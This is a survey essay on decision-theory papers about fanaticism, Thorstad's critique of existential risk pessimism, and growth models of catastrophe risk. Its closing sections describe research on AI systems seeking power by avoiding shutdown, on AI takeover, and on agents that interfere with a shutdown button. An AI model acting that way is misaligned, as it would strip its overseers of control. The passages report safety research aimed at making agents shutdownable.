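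Wilkinson makes the same objection using ancient Egypt, since it seems absurd that we might have to study Egyptology before deciding what to do today. A critic of fanaticism can try to avoid this by accepting Background Independence, the principle that adding the same fixed value to every outcome never changes the ranking of two options. But Wilkinson uses a theorem from Tarsney's *Exceeding expectations* (2020) to show that uncertainty about Egypt can still matter.

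Suppose someone can either save one life for certain or take a one-in-a-billion chance of saving a vast number. We can set any target for the total value of the world, which includes the unknown value of ancient Egypt. Saving the one life makes the difference between missing and reaching the target only if the world would otherwise fall short by one life or less, while a successful gamble makes up any shortfall. Suppose also that our uncertainty about Egypt follows a Cauchy distribution (a bell-shaped curve with very thick tails), with an even chance that our middle estimate is wrong by more than a billion lives. For a target in the middle of the curve, the certain life makes the difference with a probability of about 3 in 10 billion, and the gamble with a probability of 5 in 10 billion. If the prize is large enough, the gamble also does better for every other target, so it is better by stochastic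 dominance. A critic who would refuse the gamble if they knew all about Egypt therefore has to accept it when they are this uncertain.

Wilkinson thinks the Indology objection is even more serious. In this version, the uncertainty is about the Indus Valley civilisation, which archaeologists still have a lot to learn about. Years of research could reveal exactly how much value it contained. Whatever the research found, the critic would conclude by Background Independence that the gamble is no better than the certain life. Yet until they do the research, they have to rank the gamble higher. The objection adds a reflection principle, on which an option is no better than another now if it would be no better whatever we learned.

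### What it costs to accept

Fanaticism has its own paradoxes. The St Petersburg gamble gives a 1/2 chance of saving two lives, a 1/4 chance of saving four, a 1/8 chance of saving eight, and so on without end. Each possible result adds one life to the expected value, so the expected value is infinite even though every result is finite. Someone who wins a billion lives should therefore want to swap them for another go. Without assuming expected value theory, Beckstead and Thomas prove that anyone who accepts recklessness, transitivity and a weak dominance principle must also accept that gambles like this are better than any of their possible outcomes.

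Recklessness also leads to an obsession with infinity. If some finite payoff makes a tiny chance worth taking, an infinite payoff must too. Beckstead and Thomas imagine an advanced civilisation that is nearly sure infinite value is impossible. It can build a utopia or keep looking for a way to create infinite value, and if it is reckless it will probably spend nearly everything on the search, perhaps for ever. They admit that the two aims may coincide for us, since a flourishing civilisation is also the most likely to find infinite value if it exists. But recklessness would still change our reasons in strange ways. The main reason not to smoke would be the chance of living until someone discovers how to provide infinite value, and lung cancer would be a relatively minor consideration.

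Someone who is unsure which theory is right may still end up with reckless preferences overall. This happens if they give any credence at all to a reckless theory and weigh theories by expected utility in the standard way. Beckstead and Thomas suggest that this could equally be a reason to reject that way of weighing theories.

### Russell's objections and Wilkinson's reply

In *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (2021), Jeffrey Sanford Russell uses St Petersburg-style gambles against the arguments about Egypt and the Indus Valley. The worry about remote events rests on a general principle called separability, which says that adding the same background, even an uncertain one, to two options shouldn't change their ranking. Russell shows that separability contradicts stochastic dominance if all that matters is the number of happy lives.

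Wilkinson's later paper, *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, contains a simple version of the problem. Option H gives a St Petersburg gamble if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Option T does the reverse, so the two are equally good. Now suppose that a distant galaxy will get H whatever we do, based on the same coin flip. If we choose H, both places win or both get nothing, whereas if we choose T, exactly one wins.

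| Probability | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total lives if we choose H | 0 | 4 | 8 | 16 | … |
| Total lives if we choose T | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | … |

T is now clearly better, so what happens in the distant galaxy matters after all.

Russell objects that the Indology argument's reflection principle, combined with stochastic dominance, implies that fanaticism is false. Suppose there are two independent St Petersburg gambles, one of which always pays one extra life. That gamble is better by stochastic dominance. But whatever finite number of lives it pays, the other gamble, still unplayed, is better than that number, so the reflection principle implies that the gamble with the extra life isn't better. Fanatics can't avoid gambles like these, so they have to give up the reflection principle, a premise of the argument for their view.

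Russell leaves open whether fanaticism is true. Weaker forms of both principles support it, such as separability restricted to backgrounds with finitely many possible outcomes. But it's hard to find a reason for the weaker forms that isn't also a reason for the stronger ones. Opponents of fanaticism can keep the stronger forms of both principles if they accept that a galaxy can contain so much value that more happy lives there add almost none. Russell finds every option strange and thinks it is too early to be confident in any of them.

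Wilkinson replies by restricting separability to backgrounds that are statistically independent of our options. The problem with H and T arises only because the same coin decides what happens in both places. Our choices today aren't correlated with events in ancient Egypt, so the argument from uncertainty about Egypt needs only the restricted principle. Wilkinson also gives a reason to accept this principle and not the full one. Whatever we might learn about Egypt, we would face the same two options, with the same amount added to every outcome. Nothing relevant differs between these cases, so if one option is better in each of them, it is better now. This reasoning doesn't apply to learning the result of a St Petersburg gamble, because that changes the options themselves.

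Restricting the principle deals with the contradictions that Russell found, although Wilkinson says only that "as far as I can tell" the restricted principle is consistent with fanaticism and stochastic dominance. But Wilkinson acknowledges that the restricted principle and stochastic dominance together imply almost all the verdicts of expected value theory, and the 2022 paper was attractive mainly because its premises were much weaker than that theory. Anyone who thinks some aversion to risk is reasonable when lives are at stake now has a reason to reject the restricted principle.

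### Tarsney's middle position

In *Exceeding expectations*, Tarsney proposes stochastic dominance as a general rule for choice under uncertainty. If neither option dominates the other, either is permissible. Since we are very unsure how much value the universe contains, the reasoning in the Egypt example applies widely, and the rule agrees with expected value theory in many ordinary cases. It generally doesn't require extreme gambles. According to Wilkinson, Tarsney argues from estimates of the number of inhabited planets that the rule requires many gambles whose chance of success is at least one in a billion, and probably some with much lower chances. Russell calls this rejection of fanaticism "half-hearted", because the rule doesn't make an extreme gamble worse than the safe option either.

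Tarsney's *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (2023) criticises the view that rationality requires us to refuse some long shots however large the prize. Tarsney argues that real choices are rarely between a sure thing and a long shot. For example, a voter's candidate usually has a reasonable chance of winning already, and one more vote raises that chance very slightly. Someone who dislikes fanaticism should also dislike giving up a sure benefit for an arbitrarily small shift in probability. But Tarsney proves that a general ban on such sacrifices conflicts with three plausible principles: that preferences don't run in circles, that a minimal dominance principle holds, and that for any outcome there could be a better one and a worse one.

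The usual theories for avoiding fanaticism don't impose such a ban. With an upper limit on utility, or with tail discounting, a small shift in a middling probability can matter as much as it does under expected value theory. Tarsney credits Petra Kosonen and others with earlier, similar observations about tail discounting. He concludes that people who find fanaticism counterintuitive should prefer a middle position, on which rationality requires neither fanatical nor anti-fanatical preferences.

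### Existential risk

Existential risk resembles voting in this respect. Many researchers think that human extinction and survival both have a substantial probability with or without a particular donation, and that the donation shifts these probabilities slightly. Someone who ignores outcomes with a probability of one in a million or less therefore still has to count extinction and survival, and the small shift in their probabilities. They can, however, ignore the most speculative payoffs, such as the one-in-a-million chance of vast simulated populations in Tarsney's model.

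The size of the shift matters more on Tarsney's dominance view. On Greaves and MacAskill's guess, spending $1 billion on AI safety would lower the probability of catastrophe by about 1 in 100,000, far above the one-in-a-billion threshold. If the effect is proportional to the money, a $10,000 donation would lower it by 1 in 10 billion, below the threshold. The comparison is rough, since the threshold comes from simpler gambles and could be much lower. If it's about right, a government might be required to spend the $1 billion, while 100,000 donors who could together achieve the same thing would each be free to buy bednets instead.

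## Thorstad's argument on existential risk, and the papers on AI and growth

In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad (2022) criticises longtermism without rejecting expected value theory or denying that future people matter. He targets two beliefs that often go together: that existential risk this century is very high (existential risk pessimism), and that the best available ways of reducing it have astronomical value (the astronomical value thesis). Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, puts the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, and participants at a 2008 conference in Oxford gave a median estimate of 19 per cent for extinction. Thorstad uses 20 per cent. He argues that pessimism usually makes spending on reducing the risk less valuable, even though it looks like a reason to spend more.

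### The Simple Model

Thorstad starts from a model of Ord's. Every century of human life has the same value v, every century carries the same risk r, and every catastrophe is extinction. The probability of surviving the first n centuries is (1 − r)ⁿ, so the expected value of the world is:

V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20 per cent, the world is worth four centuries of human life. At 0.1 per cent, it is worth 999.

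Now suppose we can cut this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and can't affect later centuries. This raises our chance of surviving the century by fr. If we survive, we get this century's value plus the expected value of everything after it, which comes to v + v(1 − r)/r, or v/r. The cut is therefore worth:

fr × v/r = fv

The value of reducing this century's risk by a given proportion doesn't depend on how high the risk is. If the risk is 20 per cent per century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth adds two percentage points to our chance of survival, and survival is worth five centuries. If the risk is 2 per cent, the same cut adds only 0.2 points, but survival is worth fifty centuries. The cut is worth 0.1v in both cases, where v is the value of one century, and even removing all of this century's risk is worth only v.

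Greaves and MacAskill guess that $1 billion of spending on AI safety lowers the probability of catastrophe by 1 in 100,000. If so, and if each century contains 10 billion lives, then with a constant risk of 20 per cent per century the money still saves about 500,000 lives in expectation, or 0.05 per $100. That is a two-thousandth of their figure for a future of 10¹⁴ people, but twice their figure for bednets. The model therefore removes most of the advantage over bednets, and whether any remains depends on how effective the spending is.

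Thorstad tries several ways of restoring the margin. One is to compare cuts of equal size in percentage points, since halving a risk of 20 per cent may be harder than halving one of 2 per cent. This makes things worse for the pessimist, because a cut of 0.1 points is worth 0.005v when the risk is 20 per cent and 0.5v when it is 0.2 per cent.

Future centuries may also be more valuable than ours. If value grows linearly, so that the tenth century is worth ten times the first, the cut is worth fv/r. If it grows quadratically, so that the tenth is worth a hundred times the first, the cut is worth fv(2 − r)/r². The journal version, *High risk, low reward*, adds cubic growth, which is roughly what steady expansion through space would produce. The table gives the value of a 10 per cent cut in this century's risk.

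| Growth in value | Risk of 20% a century | 2% | 0.2% | 0.02% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| Linear | 0.5v | 5v | 50v | 500v |
| Quadratic | 4.5v | 495v | 49,950v | 5 million v |
| Cubic | 60.5v | 73,505v | 75 million v | 75 billion v |

Growth can make the cut astronomically valuable, but mainly for people who think the risk is low. Lasting reductions don't help much either. If we could cut the risk by 10 per cent in every future century, a pessimist should value that at five-ninths of v. A 90 per cent cut in every century would be worth 45v.

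### A short time of perils

The pessimist's best option is the time of perils hypothesis: the present danger will pass, and leave humanity almost completely safe if it gets through. Suppose the danger lasts N centuries, including this one, and the risk then drops to q for good. The cut is now worth:

fv[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + fr(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × v(1 − q)/q

The first part is at most fv. The second is the extra chance of surviving this century, times the chance of surviving the rest of the dangerous period, times the value of the safe future beyond it. If r is 20 per cent, a 10 per cent cut in this century's risk has the following values.

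| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3v | 0.1v |

(Thorstad's text gives the later risk in the 160v case as 0.1 per cent, but his formula and table give 0.01 per cent.) So the danger has to be short and the safety afterwards nearly complete. *High risk, low reward* compares this to the situation of someone with a 20 per cent chance of dying each day. It makes sense for them to spend a lot on surviving if the danger lasts only for the weekend, but if it lasts all year, they will almost certainly die whatever they do and would do better to enjoy the time they have.

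Tarsney's model supports the same conclusion. In the version with space settlement, his existential risk grant beats public health only if nullifying events have a rate below about 0.000135 a year. A constant risk of 20 per cent a century comes to about 0.0022 a year, roughly sixteen times that threshold. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, converts the threshold to about 1.34 per cent a century and notes that many authors put the risk higher. But Tarsney's rate applies only after the first thousand years, so a pessimist who expects the danger to be over by then can still favour the grant.

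### Reasons to expect the risk to fall

Pessimists think existential risk is high because technology has given us new ways to destroy ourselves. Future technology will be more powerful, which suggests the risk will rise, so anyone who expects it to fall has to explain why.

The astronomer Carl Sagan, who wrote of a "time of perils", thought humanity had become powerful faster than it had become wise. Ord hopes that it will mature by acquiring virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad answers that nobody has explained how this would lower the risk enough. A country with 5 per cent of the world's population already bears 5 per cent of the loss from extinction, so a united world would have at most twenty times as much reason to prevent it. The risk, however, has to fall by a factor of 2,000, from 20 per cent to 0.01 per cent. The comparison is loose, because twenty times the concern might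 cut the risk by much more than a factor of twenty, but Ord still has to explain how the risk would fall that far.

Settling other planets would protect us from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts the total natural risk for the next century at only 1 in 10,000 and attributes most of the danger to engineered pathogens and AI. Thorstad doubts that an AI system able to take over the Earth would fail to take over Mars. He may dismiss the protection against pandemics too quickly, since a Martian colony would have airlocks and, for many pathogens, plenty of warning. Distance would give more protection once humanity had spread across many light years, but that is millennia away.

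Thorstad thinks economic growth is probably the best argument. In Aschenbrenner's 2020 model, people produce consumption goods C and safety goods H, and the risk at any time is kCᵃ/Hᵇ, where k, a and b are positive constants. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they shift work into safety. The risk rises at first and then falls towards zero. Economists call this shape a Kuznets curve, after Simon Kuznets, who proposed it for income inequality, and some see it in pollution too. But if risk grows quickly with the size of the economy and the returns to research diminish rapidly, a catastrophe may be impossible to avert.

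Thorstad objects that the dangers pessimists fear most come from technology, not consumption. Safety research can also be dangerous. A technology for deflecting asteroids away from the Earth could also deflect them towards it, and Ord thinks developing it would be a bad idea. Finally, the model assumes that society divides its resources in the best way, but in practice each country would like others to pay for safety.

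Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, rebuilt the model and believe it withstands Thorstad's criticism. Risk now rises directly with the level of technology A. Society chooses the fraction x of its possible consumption that it keeps, and gives up the rest for safety:

consumption = Ax, risk = kAᵃxᵇ, where b > a > 0 and b > 1

Because b is larger than a, people can hold the risk steady and still get richer. Suppose a is 1 and b is 2. If technology advances a hundredfold, cutting x to a tenth keeps the risk where it was, and people consume ten times as much as before. Cutting x further lowers the risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that if the benefit of extra consumption falls off quickly enough, the best policy gives humanity a chance of avoiding catastrophe for ever, even when the planner discounts the future. The risk has to keep falling for humanity to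 have that chance. A constant risk makes catastrophe almost certain eventually, while a risk that starts at 20 per cent per century and halves every century leaves about a 65 per cent chance that it never happens.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also argue that faster technological progress usually improves the odds of long-run survival, because humanity spends less time at each dangerous stage and sooner becomes rich enough to want safety. The argument concerns progress across the board, and wouldn't hold if dangerous technologies advanced much faster than protective ones. In the December 2025 version, they conclude that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and may easily be high.

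The new model deals with Thorstad's point about technology but not his point about politics, because its hopeful result still depends on a planner spending enough on safety. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, add that people might lock in the values of a powerful AI system before they realise that growth is raising the risk, and that the shift to safety might then never happen. Also, if risk takes twenty centuries to fall, the model does little to support the astronomical value thesis.

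### AI as the way out, and other replies

Thorstad's most obvious omission is AI. In a footnote, he sets aside the argument that advanced AI might end the time of perils, for instance by giving control of civilisation to a single entity able to manage the risks. He says the questions are too difficult to address in a paper. But many pessimists regard this argument as the main reason to expect safety. Ord attributes 10 percentage points of his one-in-six estimate to AI, and much of that danger may come only once, when the first very capable systems arrive. Surviving that moment would still leave the other risks, so the pessimists' argument also depends on AI being good at preventing engineered pandemics and wars. Thorstad's conclusion is therefore only that the arguments for a short time of perils are weak if AI is left out.

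The hypothesis can also matter even if it is improbable. Someone who gives a 10 per cent chance to the most favourable case in the table, and otherwise accepts the Simple Model, should value the cut at about 16v. Thorstad calls the arguments for the hypothesis inconclusive, but to refute the astronomical value thesis he would need to show that the hypothesis is extremely unlikely.

Another reply is that a constant risk is implausible, because survival is evidence of safety. Suppose we think it equally likely that the true risk is 20 per cent a century or 0.1 per cent. If humanity is still here after twenty centuries, the lower figure is almost certainly right, and our estimate should have fallen from about 10 per cent to 0.3 per cent. This is correct, but it doesn't help the pessimist's case. In the Simple Model, a 10 per cent cut in risk is worth 0.1v whether the risk is high or low, so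 not knowing which it is makes no difference. The cut is worth more only if the risk is high now and low later.

*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* makes a better point, that even if humanity is doomed in the long run, it could first produce immense value, for example by creating huge numbers of happy digital minds. Suppose that after five centuries, each century is a million times as valuable as ours. With a constant existential risk of 20 per cent per century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth about 33,000 times the value of our century. Thorstad's growth models don't include a jump like this. He doubts that people will expand so fast, and suspects that appeals to infinite value lead back to fanaticism.

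*Extinction risk and longtermism* defends longtermism by disputing pessimism about the level of risk. Its author cites the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, who suggests that a common assumption of 0.1 per cent a year is at least ten times too high, and adds that a nuclear war would probably leave survivors. Thorstad can accept all this, since he agrees that the case for reducing existential risk is strongest when the risk is low.

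### Mistakes in the arithmetic

Thorstad's *Three mistakes* is about how longtermists calculate the benefits of reducing existential risk. The first mistake is to treat the risk over the whole future as something we can change. Bostrom imagines a billion people living on Earth at any time for a billion years, or 10¹⁶ lives in all, and says that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would save 100 million of them. Thorstad replies that even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting that long requires a risk of no more than about two in a million per century, which is about 100,000 times lower than the pessimist's 20 per cent. Our generation controls only the next few centuries at best.

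The second mistake is to ignore background risk. Someone saved from a pandemic may still die in a nuclear war. Thorstad returns to the $250 billion pandemic programme. Millett and Snyder-Beattie used one method to estimate its cost at $18 to $50 per year of life saved. If humanity also faces a total risk of 20 per cent a century, the cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000. If the money lowers the risk only in this century, the cost is $35,000 to $100,000, compared with about $100 for the best global health charities. Even with Millett and Snyder-Beattie's highest estimate of pandemic risk, it is $250 to $1,000. Governments often pay far more than that for a year of life, so the programme could still be a good use of public money even if it is a poor choice for a donor.

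The third mistake is to assume that people will fill whatever space is available. Fertility is falling nearly everywhere. The economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears project that if it settles at 1.66 births per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, compared with 50 million billion in one of MacAskill's scenarios. Thorstad also slows space settlement in Tarsney's model by giving settlers a thousand years to fill each new planet before moving on. The rate of nullifying events then has to be below 0.0000145 a year, nearly ten times lower than before. Fertility projections over many centuries are very uncertain, and they don't cover digital minds. Thorstad accepts that digital populations might grow much more readily, which would make them more important to longtermists.

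### Preventing catastrophes without longtermism

Even if Thorstad is right, governments may still spend too little on preventing catastrophes. Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that governments spend far too little even if future generations don't count at all. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Combining Ord's estimates for AI (10 per cent), engineered pandemics (3 per cent) and nuclear war (5 per cent) gives at least a 17 per cent chance of one in the next hundred years. On these estimates, the average American has about a 1 per cent chance of dying in one in the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

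They propose a package of vaccines, pathogen monitoring, arms control and AI safety research costing less than $400 billion over ten years, and judge that it would lower the ten-year risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. In a population of 330 million, that saves about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million per life, the US Department of Transportation's lowest figure, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7 per cent a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, of which about 80 per cent goes to people already alive.

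The 0.1-point figure is a judgement, but even at this high discount rate the package's benefits would equal its costs if it lowered the risk by about 0.06 points, roughly a thirtieth of the total. Shulman and Thornley's best guess is 0.5 points, and with less cautious values for the other inputs the benefits are over twenty times the costs. Pessimism about existential risk also strengthens this argument, since the benefits don't depend on humanity surviving later centuries.

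They advise longtermists to ask governments only for policies that pass an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, and for projects such as refuges that voters are willing to fund for the sake of future people. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a policy that put the far future first. Such a policy could justify cutting pensions and medical care for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would reject it.

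### The papers on AI

The possibility of AI quickly transforming the world, for better or worse, matters to all these estimates. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad criticises the idea that self-improving AI systems will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He argues that this would require implausible growth, because ideas get harder to find as a field advances, one slow step can hold up a whole process, and huge increases in computing power have often brought only modest gains in performance.

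Evidence from 2026 is mixed. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, the evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). About 88 per cent of its code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. A month later, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, The News International reported. The feedback that Thorstad doubted now seems to exist at at least one leading company. A doubling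 is still far short of a singularity, which requires each improvement to lead to the next quickly enough to overcome the growing difficulty of research. Changes in the rate over the next few years will be much better evidence than the doubling.

*Economic growth under transformative AI*, by Trammell and the economist Anton Korinek, surveys AI's possible effects on the economy, including faster growth in output per person and a change in the share of income that goes to workers.

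Other papers discuss whether capable AI systems would try to take control. Alexander Turner and colleagues had proved theorems showing that, in many environments, the best strategy for most possible goals is to keep options open. For example, if shutting down leads to one outcome and staying on leaves ten others available, an agent whose favourite outcome is chosen at random does best by staying on in ten cases out of eleven. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad argues that the leading theorems of this kind face five challenges. The example shows one gap in them, because developers don't choose an AI system's goals at random, and keeping options open falls far short of disempowering humanity. This weakens one argument for expecting a takeover but isn't evidence that AI systems will be safe. In *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, Bales analyses the conditions under which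 AI systems gaining power would mean humans losing it, without estimating how likely a takeover is.

In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley takes on the narrower engineering problem of designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to cause or prevent the pressing, and otherwise does its job well. He proves that agents meeting some innocent-looking conditions will often interfere with the button, even when they have to give something up to do so. The more patient the agent, the more it will give up to interfere.

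Thornley proposes training agents to have no preference between being shut down sooner and later, while still preferring better results to worse ones for any given length of operation. The agent then has no reason to sacrifice results to change when shutdown happens. A merely indifferent agent would choose to stay on longer for any small benefit, whereas Thornley's agent would still have no preference. He and several co-authors tested part of the idea in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, using simple agents that collect coins in a small grid. The training reward shrank each time an agent repeated the same length of run. The agents learned to choose between short and long runs more or less at random, and to collect coins effectively in both. They are far simpler than the systems that worry Thornley, and the experiment doesn't test whether a capable system would keep such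 preferences when it had other goals.
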